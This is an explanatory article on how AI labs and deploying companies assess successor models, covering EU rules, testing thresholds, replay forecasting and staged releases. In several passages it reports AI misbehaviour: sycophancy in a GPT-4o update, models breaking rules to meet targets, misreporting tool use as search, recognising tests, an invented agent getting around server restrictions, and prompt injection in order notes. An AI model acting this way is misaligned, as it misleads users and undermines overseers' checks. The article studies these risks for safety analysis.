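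If a model qualifies, its developer need not have independent evaluators test it before release, give them free access afterwards, or publish a summary of the model's safety report. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly report updates otherwise required for its most capable models. The developer must still identify the risks, submit a safety report that justifies the comparison, and report serious incidents.

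Under the benchmark condition, a more capable successor will usually fail a comparison with its predecessor. GPT-6 Astra, for example, could not have qualified against GPT-5.6 Sol for cyberattacks. The rule is more useful for a company's smaller models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a lab that releases Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the lab shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and puts similar safeguards on the other two, it has little left to do for them.

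The reference model does not have to be the predecessor. A new Sonnet that is more capable than the last one could still qualify if it is compared with a stronger Opus that has passed the full assessment.

The rule guards well against a gradual build-up of risk. A model that qualified by comparison may have skipped parts of the full assessment, and apparently it cannot serve as the reference for another model until the developer completes them. A model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as the reference without this assessment. The rule is weaker against changes in how models behave. Low benchmark scores show that a model is less capable, but they may not show that it is more likely to misbehave. The condition about tendencies covers only "known" differences and other reasonable grounds for concern, so a developer that looks less carefully may find fewer reasons to disqualify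 its model.

Outsiders would also struggle to check the comparison, because the rule removes both the public summary and the requirement for independent testing. CSET criticises the limited publication under the code for reducing public scrutiny.

The law around the code changed in 2026. The AI Omnibus, which amends the AI Act, took effect on July 27. It delays some obligations, mainly for high-risk AI systems, and eases requirements for certain businesses, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL explains that since August 2, the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models and require developers to reduce risks. A weak comparison therefore carries more legal risk for a developer than it did in 2025.

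Some companies' safety frameworks let them accept more risk if a rival is already deploying a potentially unsafe system. At a July 2026 meeting, the EU's AI Office told signatories that companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). A rival's model is a poor reference for safety because it may itself be dangerous.

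### When labs repeat the full tests

The labs use their own rules to decide when a successor needs full testing. Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released in August 2025, less than three months after Opus 4, did not need it. Under the policy described in Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, a model required comprehensive safety tests only if it was "notably more capable" than the last model that had undergone them. *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, a post on LessWrong, quotes the two ways to meet that standard:

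- The model's results on automated tests in risky areas correspond to at least four times the effective compute. Effective compute is a measure of progress that counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements has accumulated.

Opus 4.1 met neither condition, so the policy did not require the full tests. Anthropic still published a system card and released the model under the same level of protection as Opus 4.

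Anthropic compared each model with the last one that had undergone full tests, so small improvements would eventually add up and trigger the rule. The six-month condition also covers better prompts and tools, which can make even an unchanged model more capable.

The rule is weak because it measures the size of a change but not its direction. A week of training could make a model more likely to deceive people without making it more capable. The goblin habit in OpenAI's models came from a reward that had nothing to do with general ability. A capability threshold is a sensible way to decide when to repeat expensive tests of dangerous abilities, but a poor reason to skip tests of conduct.

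The review of DeepMind's argument describes a rule in the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card. Google sets an alert threshold below each dangerous level of capability. If a model stays under that threshold, Google assumes that the models it develops before the next regular round of tests will not reach the dangerous level.

An alert threshold works only if capabilities grow slowly enough between tests. Suppose a lab tests every six months and a capability score doubles every four months. The score would grow about 2.8-fold between tests (2^1.5), so the threshold could be no higher than about 35% of the dangerous level. If progress speeds up, the lab has to lower the threshold or test more often. The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy shows that a single replacement can take success on a dangerous task from never to nearly always.

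Anthropic has since moved away from strict thresholds. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an outside summary, Anthropic introduced regular Risk Reports in version 3.0 of its policy and now puts more emphasis on an overall assessment of risk. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, also provides for these reports. When a new model is significantly more capable, the company must publish a discussion of how the model changes the analysis. This approach leaves more room for judgement, which helps with risks that no threshold anticipated but makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company has broken its own rule.

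Anthropic now combines new tests with comparisons to other models, as in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.8. It tested the model's abilities in biological and chemical weapons and in automated AI research, and looked for serious misalignment. It concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance capabilities beyond its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, and that catastrophic risk from deploying it remained low given the current safeguards. Yet without safeguards, Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than its own predecessor on most cyber tests, so whether it counts as an advance depends on which model it is compared with.

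Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview to the public. The comparison with this stronger model is good evidence that Opus 4.8 creates no new kind of dangerous ability, but Mythos Preview's record with selected users is weak evidence of what happens when anyone can use a model nearly as capable. The safeguards and their test results matter more for predicting that.

### How medical regulators handle changes

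Medical device regulators have faced the same question for decades. Under US law, many manufacturers can sell a new device if they show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, the change must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and data must show that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the old one.

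Medical device manufacturers can build long chains of comparisons, as an AI lab does when it compares each model only with the one before. DePuy brought a metal-on-metal hip implant to the US market this way and recalled it in 2010, after many patients needed repeat surgery. Each comparison in the chain may be reasonable, yet the final device can have a fault that the original did not.

For changes to an existing device, the FDA also accepts predetermined change control plans. Congress wrote them into law in December 2022, and the agency published final guidance for AI software two years later. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve, and assesses their risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, though changes outside the plan may need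 one.

Such a plan suits a company that wants to retrain a program for reading X-rays on more images, because it can say in advance what will change. Nobody can list everything that will change when Sonnet 5.5 replaces Sonnet 4.5, but the support company can still borrow the part of the plan that sets out tests and pass marks. If the staff decide before seeing the successor's results how many forbidden refund promises they will accept, they will find it harder to lower the standard afterwards.

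## What does it cost to stay with the old model?

Rebuilding a safety argument for every new model takes so much work that a company may prefer to keep the old one until the provider retires it. But staying also means accepting mistakes that a better model would have avoided, which are easy to overlook because nobody tallies them.

In the earlier test of 100 customer questions, the support company's old model answered 80 correctly and the successor answered 88. At 10,000 questions a day, the successor would give 800 fewer wrong answers daily, so a 180-day delay would mean 144,000 extra mistakes. Staff catch some of the old model's errors, but that takes their time. Waiting only postpones the work of switching, because the provider will eventually retire the old model.

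### How much capability a delay costs

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their ability with a "time horizon". This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the time horizon on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, doubles about every 3.6 months. Over a six-month delay, the gain is:

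2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2

The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours. On this trend, a deployer six months behind would be using a model with a time horizon of eight or nine hours.

The growth rate seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If 3.6 months were wrong by that much, time horizons would still grow by a factor of between 2.9 and 3.6 in six months. The time horizons are less certain than their growth rate, because a systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve them.

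The same multiple can also represent very different gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

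The gain in a particular product may be much smaller than threefold. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. A new hire with little background knowledge could take them on, whereas an experienced employee's work draws on past conversations and familiarity with the company. Models do worse on messier tasks, and their scores drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of using an automatic check. METR also expects time horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work.

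*Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, adds that the speed-up it found was mainly in programming and mathematics. Computers can easily check answers in these fields, so labs can train models on them intensively. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have accelerated as much where answers are harder to check.

A refund question takes a person a few minutes, and the answer depends on the shop's own rules. The support company therefore gains little from a model that can finish a 27-hour programming task. It needs a model that is right nearly every time on short questions, but METR usually measures the length of task a model can complete half the time. METR expects a similar trend at higher levels of reliability, but measuring a 99% time horizon would require many more tasks, all of them very short.

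### Gains in actual work

The best controlled comparison is a pilot study, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). The researchers randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released about four months apart. Each participant had eight hours of active work to speed up a program for fine-tuning models. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, so it was 1.8 times as fast. This is a large gain, but it comes from a single task of the kind that AI models do best.

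OpenAI compared two successive models on OSWorld 2.0, a set of tasks that involve operating a computer. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes per task. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes, so it failed a fifth less often and finished sooner. However, OpenAI simulated the times and ran the comparison itself.

Results from everyday use are less consistent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the AI agents that the company's researchers use. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the share of tasks the agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The researchers also changed which tasks they handed over, so part of the improvement may come from better delegation.

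The average also covers very different kinds of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference (running a trained model).

Losing access to a stronger model barely changed how much of programmers' work others accepted into shared projects, according to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a study by Yining Hua of Harvard. A US export-control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, and programmers who used it had to go back to an older model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, until July 1. Five model upgrades in 2026 did not reliably raise the acceptance rate either. Starting to use a coding agent at all made a much bigger difference.

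The interruption lasted less than three weeks, and the programmers may have put off their hardest tasks until Fable 5 returned. The measure also doesn't capture time saved or improvements in code quality. Even so, the result suggests that something other than the model was limiting their output. If colleagues can review only ten changes a day, a model that writes twenty won't double the work that gets accepted.

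Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues more broadly against relying on benchmarks. He converted models' scores on a general capability index into METR-style time horizons and compared these with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the converted time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The conversion adds uncertainty, and employees may describe tasks less clearly than a benchmark does, but these problems probably don't account for such large differences.

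Even the strongest models have trouble with ordinary office work. Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The support company should therefore give more weight to the eight points its successor gained on real customer questions than to METR's threefold increase.

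### Are newer models safer?

Even a company that doesn't need the extra ability would have a strong reason to switch if the successor were safer. One danger is prompt injection, in which someone hides hostile instructions in material the model reads. A customer could write "approve a full refund" in the delivery notes of an order, and the assistant might treat this as an instruction from the company.

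Newer models mostly do better than older ones in their developers' own tests, but outside tests show both improvements and declines. The table compares earlier and later versions.

| Tester | Versions | What the test measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra | Refusing cyber requests that use jailbreaks | Better: 59% → 91.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra | Going beyond an authorised target | Better: 48% → 0% |
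| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 → Sonnet 5 | Resisting prompt injection | Better |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Chat version of GPT-5, August → October 2025 | Encouraging delusions | Better: mostly harmful → mostly helpful |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.1 → GPT-5.5 | Seriously breaking rules to meet a work target | Worse: 6.3% → 21.2% |
| Li and colleagues | Grok 4.1 → Grok 4.20 | Seriously breaking rules to meet a work target | Worse: 40.0% → 62.8% |
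| Fan and colleagues | Gemma, over three generations | Avoiding common misconceptions | Worse: 44.8% → 29.7% |

OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra caused fewer misaligned outcomes than any other frontier model it tested on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. OpenAI gave the models the same basic tools and left out the extra protections its customers normally get. That makes the comparison fairer, but most customers don't use this setup.

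Developers have an interest in good results, but there are other reasons for the difference. They train models to fix weaknesses they already know about, then test for those weaknesses. Outside researchers often look for different ones, and may be more likely to publish when they find that a new model is worse. A successor that recognises tests can also look safer than it is, which is a particular concern with Astra's 0%.

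The evidence conflicts on whether newer models resist attacks better. Despite the improvement on OpenAI's jailbreak tests, *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* found newer GPT and Claude models easier to attack. The choice of attacks may explain the difference.

The successor should usually make fewer factual errors, since accuracy rose in nearly all of Sheng and Lu's comparisons. But Gemma's results suggest that one kind of error can become more common even as a model improves overall. GPT-5's behaviour on harmful advice reversed within two months, which suggests that the exact snapshot matters more than the generation. A company that runs a mental-health service would therefore learn little about the risk of harmful advice from knowing only that GPT-5 is newer than GPT-4o.

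### How a fixed model's risk can grow

A pinned model can become riskier even if its weights never change, because people learn how to attack it. Suppose a certain phrase makes the support assistant promise a refund against company policy three times in ten. If only one customer knows the phrase and tries it once a day, the assistant makes about two such promises a week. If that customer posts the phrase on a forum and 200 people a day try it, the assistant makes about 60 a day.

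Defenders also benefit from time. Once the staff know the phrase, they can block it, and after a year they may have blocked dozens like it. The successor has weaknesses that neither side has found yet, and attackers have more reason to study a model that many companies are adopting. An old model is most dangerous when its weaknesses are public and nobody is maintaining the filters around it. Attackers' tools improve too, and models as capable as those that broke into the UK institute's test network could help people find new tricks to use against an older model.

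A model's knowledge also goes out of date. According to a personal wiki page, *Anthropic Claude 4 Model Family*, Claude Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge ends in February 2025. Anthropic still listed the model as active in early December 2026, when that knowledge was about 22 months old. A programming assistant with old knowledge might recommend a software library that has since been found to have a security hole. Old knowledge is less of a problem for the support assistant, because the company supplies the current refund policy with each question.

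Switching reduces this gap but doesn't close it. The same wiki page gives a reliable knowledge cutoff of August 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which came out in February 2026, so its knowledge was already about six months old at release. For facts that change often, giving the model up-to-date documents helps more than replacing it.

Providers also put less effort into supporting old models. In October 2025 and again in May 2026, Anthropic warned in its documentation that deprecated models were "likely to be less reliable than active models". It gave no figures. It also advised users to move to active models for the best support and reliability, so it may have meant the service around the models more than the quality of their answers.

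By December 2026, Anthropic had removed the warning and described a deprecated model as "still functional but no longer recommended". The removal doesn't show that old models have become more reliable. A provider has less reason to fix faults that affect only a few remaining customers, but without measurements, the warning is weak evidence that a deprecated model will give worse answers.

### How often a failure happens and how much damage it does

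A successor can misbehave less often than its predecessor and still cause more harm. The expected harm from a kind of failure is its frequency multiplied by the average damage each time:

expected harm = frequency × damage

If a successor fails half as often but each failure does three times as much damage, expected harm rises by 50% (0.5 × 3 = 1.5).

A more capable model mainly makes mistakes such as quoting the wrong refund period less often. Each mistake does about as much damage as before, unless the new model's mistakes are more convincing and take longer to discover. But when a model has a harmful tendency, greater ability can make its harmful attempts more likely to succeed. It then helps to split the frequency of harm into the chance that the model tries something harmful and the chance that the attempt works.

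Suppose an AI agent manages a company's servers and sometimes tries to get around a restriction instead of stopping to ask. Each time it succeeds, it causes an average of $1,000 in damage. This figure and those below are invented.

| | Chance that it tries | Chance that it succeeds | Expected damage per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 1% | 10% | $1.00 |
| New agent | 0.3% | 90% | $2.70 |

The new agent tries to get around restrictions 70% less often than the old one, but it is nine times as likely to succeed when it tries, so its expected damage is still 2.7 times as high. To cause no more harm than the old agent, it would have to try at most one-ninth as often, or in about 0.11% of tasks. The new agent would therefore look safer than the old one in a test that counts all attempts, but more dangerous in a test that counts only successful ones.

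The damage can grow as well, because companies give more capable models more responsibility. If the company lets the new agent change the payment system too, and the average damage rises to $5,000, the expected damage is $13.50 per task. Most of that increase comes from the extra access, which the company could withhold when it upgrades the model. Longer tasks also increase the damage when staff check the work only at the end, because an early mistake has more time to spread.

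An average can also hide the size of the worst case. A $10 loss in one task out of ten and a $1 million loss in one task out of a million both average $1 per task, but a small company might not survive the second.

The support assistant can only write replies, so a wrong promise does about the same harm whichever model makes it. A successor that makes fewer forbidden promises is therefore very likely safer for that company in this respect. For the agent with access to servers, a lower rate of misbehaviour isn't enough to show that the successor is safer.

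### Prices and the work of switching

A successor can be cheaper or more expensive to run than the old model, and the price per token alone doesn't determine which. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) gives measurements from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. It averaged $26.54 and 45 minutes per benchmark task, partly because it produced almost four times as many tokens as the median model. It also took more than four minutes to begin an answer, which would be far too slow for a customer in a chat window.

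The number of tokens can matter more than the price of each one. A reply that uses 2,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens costs 2.8 cents at Fable 5.2's prices. If the model first writes 1,500 tokens of reasoning, which providers usually charge as output, the cost rises to 8.8 cents. At 10,000 replies a day, that raises the daily bill from $280 to $880.

Migration also takes work. The staff fitted their instructions, checks and parsers (programs that extract the useful parts of an answer) to the old model, and may have to adapt all of them to the new one. Reliable measurements of how long this takes are hard to find, but it probably ranges from an afternoon for a simple chatbot to months for a hospital system.

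A company has to do some of this work even if it keeps its model. OpenAI plans to shut down its stored prompts on November 30, 2026, and has told customers to move the text into their own software. It plans to shut down Evals, its tool for testing models, on the same day and recommends moving to Promptfoo. GPT-4o remains available until January 14, 2027, so a company that had planned to use Evals to compare it with its successor in the last six weeks would have to rebuild its tests first.

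Skipping a version can save money. A company that moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in the autumn of 2025 has to move again before GPT-5 shuts down on December 11, 2026. One that stayed with GPT-4o has not had to migrate yet and has another month to do so. OpenAI now recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4o, so this second company would skip the whole GPT-5 family.

The drawback of skipping a model is that more things change at once. Suppose GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in three ways that could each break the company's product, and GPT-6 Luna differs from GPT-5 in three more. If the company migrates twice, its staff have three possible causes to check each time, plus three pairs of changes that might cause trouble only in combination. If it goes directly from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Luna, they have six possible causes and 15 pairs. By then, the people who wrote the original instructions may have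 left, and nobody may remember which sentences were added to correct a habit of GPT-4o.

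## How do labs release a successor they know less well?

A lab that releases a new model puts more people at risk than a company that switches to one, because the release affects the customers of every company that uses the model. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a new version of GPT-4o within days, although it had passed the company's tests and the people who tried it had liked it.

OpenAI began rolling out an update to ChatGPT on April 24 and finished the next day. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

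### An update that passed its tests

After a model's basic training, OpenAI shapes its behaviour with several rewards at once. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

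A small change in how rewards are weighted can change which answers training favours. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 7, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 6 and 9. If the user ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores 7.6 and the flattering one 7.4. At 30%, those scores are reversed, and training starts to push the model towards flattery.

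OpenAI checked the update in several ways before release:

- Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good.
- The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy.
- Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.
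- In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it.

OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the users' approval. It went with the users, and later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to improve. The ratings could therefore rise even if the answers were no better. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, adds that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A test of users' immediate preferences can't show whether flattery will harm them later.

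Staff watched the early reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night, they changed the standing instructions ChatGPT gives the model, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a problem lasting a few days could affect a great many of them.

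OpenAI then changed its rules so that problems with honesty, reliability or personality can block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results look good. The company added tests for sycophancy and planned early trials with volunteers in some cases. It had not announced the April update because it expected the effects to be subtle, but it promised to announce even small changes in future, along with their known limitations.

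The rule about testers' judgement matters most, because in April there was a warning and nobody had to act on it. The rule will sometimes delay a good model over a vague impression. The new tests did not completely solve the problem. When OpenAI released GPT-5 three months later, its chat version did badly in the delusion tests by Kirgis and colleagues.

### Replaying old conversations with the new model

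A lab also has millions of real conversations with the old model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company uses them to predict how a successor will behave. Software removes identifying details from a recent conversation and cuts it off after one of the user's messages. The new model writes the next reply, and another AI model checks it for known kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. If 10 replies in 100,000 show a fault, OpenAI forecasts the same rate after release. It then runs the same check on real replies after release to test the forecast.

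In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7.

The researchers compared these forecasts with two simpler methods. One was OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. Replay correctly predicted whether the rate of a type of misbehaviour would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where it changed by at least half, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

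The second method, which was harder to beat, was to assume that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, replay came closer to the true rate for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and its overall score was no better. It came closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed a lot, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rate stayed about the same. Nobody knows before release which rates will change, so a lab can't use replay for those and the old figures for the rest. Replay is most useful as a warning. When it predicts a large rise, staff should look at the replies themselves.

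The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the true figure was 35.2, or 21 times as many. To find the cause, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 itself, so any remaining error had to come from differences between the test system and the real service. These differences explained most of the miss. Without them, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been about 2.5-fold.

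The GPT-5.4 results are also not pure forecasts. The researchers registered predictions before the model's release but revised them six weeks later, after improving their software and before looking at the results. After looking, they corrected two mistakes in the figures used for comparison.

Replay largely keeps models from recognising tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional tests.

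Replay would probably have caught the flattering version of GPT-4o if sycophancy had been on the list of faults, because the problem was common. Otherwise, catching it would have depended on the method's automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour. Applied to old data, that search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. This one success with a fairly common fault is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many other faults the search would miss.

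OpenAI says replay can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If 500 million people each sent ten messages a week, a failure at that rate would occur 25,000 times a week. Replay also tests only one reply at a time, and it uses questions that people asked the old model, though a more capable successor may attract different ones.

The support company would learn little from these forecasts, because the researchers left out business customers and traffic from developers' applications. Outsiders can try the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models behaved better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.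 OpenAI cautions that people who agreed to share their chats may have avoided sensitive subjects.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Testers can learn about the risk of failures that didn't occur in their test. A model may refuse a dangerous request once, but give the dangerous information in one of 10,000 sampled answers to the same request. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, call the chance that an answer contains this information the request's elicitation probability. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to predict the highest one among a much larger number of requests.

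The prediction relies on a pattern in the extremes. Let *p* be the elicitation probability of the riskiest request among *n*. The method assumes that each time *n* grows tenfold, −ln *p* shrinks by the same proportion. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests works once in 10,000 attempts and the riskiest of 1,000 works once in 1,000:

| Requests | Chance that the riskiest one works | −ln *p* |
|---|---|---|
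| 100 (measured) | 0.01% | 9.21 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.1% | 6.91 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.6% | 5.18 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2% | 3.89 |

Between the two measurements, −ln *p* fell by a quarter, so the forecast lowers it by a quarter again at each further step. If the chance itself kept growing tenfold at each step instead, it would reach 10% for 100,000 requests, five times the forecast. In practice, the researchers fit the pattern to the ten riskiest requests in the test, because two points would be too unreliable.

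They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 requests to forecast the worst case among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Forecasts this crude can still separate a risk of one in a million from one in a thousand. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high, because they make a model look safer than it is. These were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

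The method relies on only ten requests, so a different test set could produce a different line. Estimating very small chances also takes a lot of computation unless the tester can read the model's probabilities directly. Most importantly, future requests must resemble the test requests. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who change their approach after each refusal, and forecasts of this kind were too low in the later tests on real users' toxic prompts.

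Replay is therefore suited to estimating how often ordinary users will meet a fairly common fault, and forecasting to estimating how bad the worst of many similar requests could be. Neither method helps much with tricks that haven't been invented yet.

### Releasing to some users first

When tests can't settle whether a model is safe to release to everyone, a lab can release it to a few customers first. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Those organisations were to use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

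This gave defenders a head start. If a model can find a security hole in widely used software, it is better for its maintainers to find the hole before criminals have a similar model. The head start lasts only until a rival lab releases an equally capable model or someone steals the weights.

A lab can also use a limited release to learn how the model behaves in real work. The lab can talk to each customer, investigate every odd result and withdraw access quickly. But vetted security teams have little reason to attack the model's safeguards, so a lab could run such a programme for a year and still know little about how well the model resists people who want to get past them.

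Everyone outside the programme is at a disadvantage. A small software firm that isn't invited has to protect its products with a weaker model, although its customers may be just as exposed. Outside researchers can't check the lab's statements about a model they can't use. The restriction may also favour large companies, which are easier to vet and more likely to have a relationship with the lab.

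### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to the general public. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Most people could therefore use the stronger model for most purposes, while anyone who asked for help with an attack was supposed to get only the weaker model's abilities.

The main drawback is that harmless requests that look dangerous also go to the weaker model. In an invented example, 100 requests in a million are dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Five dangerous requests still reach the stronger model, while the other 95 go to the weaker one along with about 10,000 harmless requests. About 99% of the requests sent to the weaker model are therefore harmless. This imbalance is typical when a filter looks for something rare.

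Rerouting is gentler than refusing, because those 10,000 people still get an answer. That answer may be worse, however, and a company that tests security software would often get such answers. Rerouting also makes it harder for a deployer to compare Fable 5 with its predecessor. If Fable 5 appears to fail on a question that its predecessor got right, a third, weaker model may have answered it.

Because the weaker model handles the flagged requests, the lab also learns little from months of public use about how the stronger one would respond to them. A clean record is evidence about the filter and the model together, so if Anthropic later loosened the filter, it would need new evidence about the model.

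A lab's plan may not decide how a release goes. The US export-control order of June 12 cut off access to Fable 5 three days after its launch. Parekh (2026) writes in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the government then restricted access to OpenAI's best models as well.

### Use inside the lab

A lab's staff use a new model before customers do, often as an agent that can edit the company's code and run experiments. An agent that weakens the lab's monitoring or leaks its own weights could do serious damage without any public release, so the lab needs some idea of how the model behaves before staff start using it.

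Replay is harder for agents because their work depends on files and systems that keep changing. Giving an untested model access to the live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another AI model to simulate the tools' responses. This simulator had a copy of the code as it stood at the time, records of past responses and read-only access to some services. They then showed a separate model pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked the extra information, the figure was only 11.6%.

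Researchers used about 120,000 sessions between OpenAI's staff and GPT-5.4 to predict how GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company. They predicted that it would misbehave more often than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but OpenAI still released it.

### Anthropic's three delays

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced three delays that apply to different stages of a model's life:

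- Training: Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's statement that no incident had prompted this.
- Internal use: for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. It is adopting this rule as an experiment.
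- Release: Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports the aim as ensuring that safety and security measures keep up with development.

The 14-day rule is meant to slow a feedback loop in which each model helps build a stronger one before anyone has understood it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days for all frontier labs.

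Two analyses estimate how much these delays would slow progress, using a model of AI development from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the project's own estimates. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay in the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

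| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI research becomes fully automated about 2 weeks later, and nearly all office work about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
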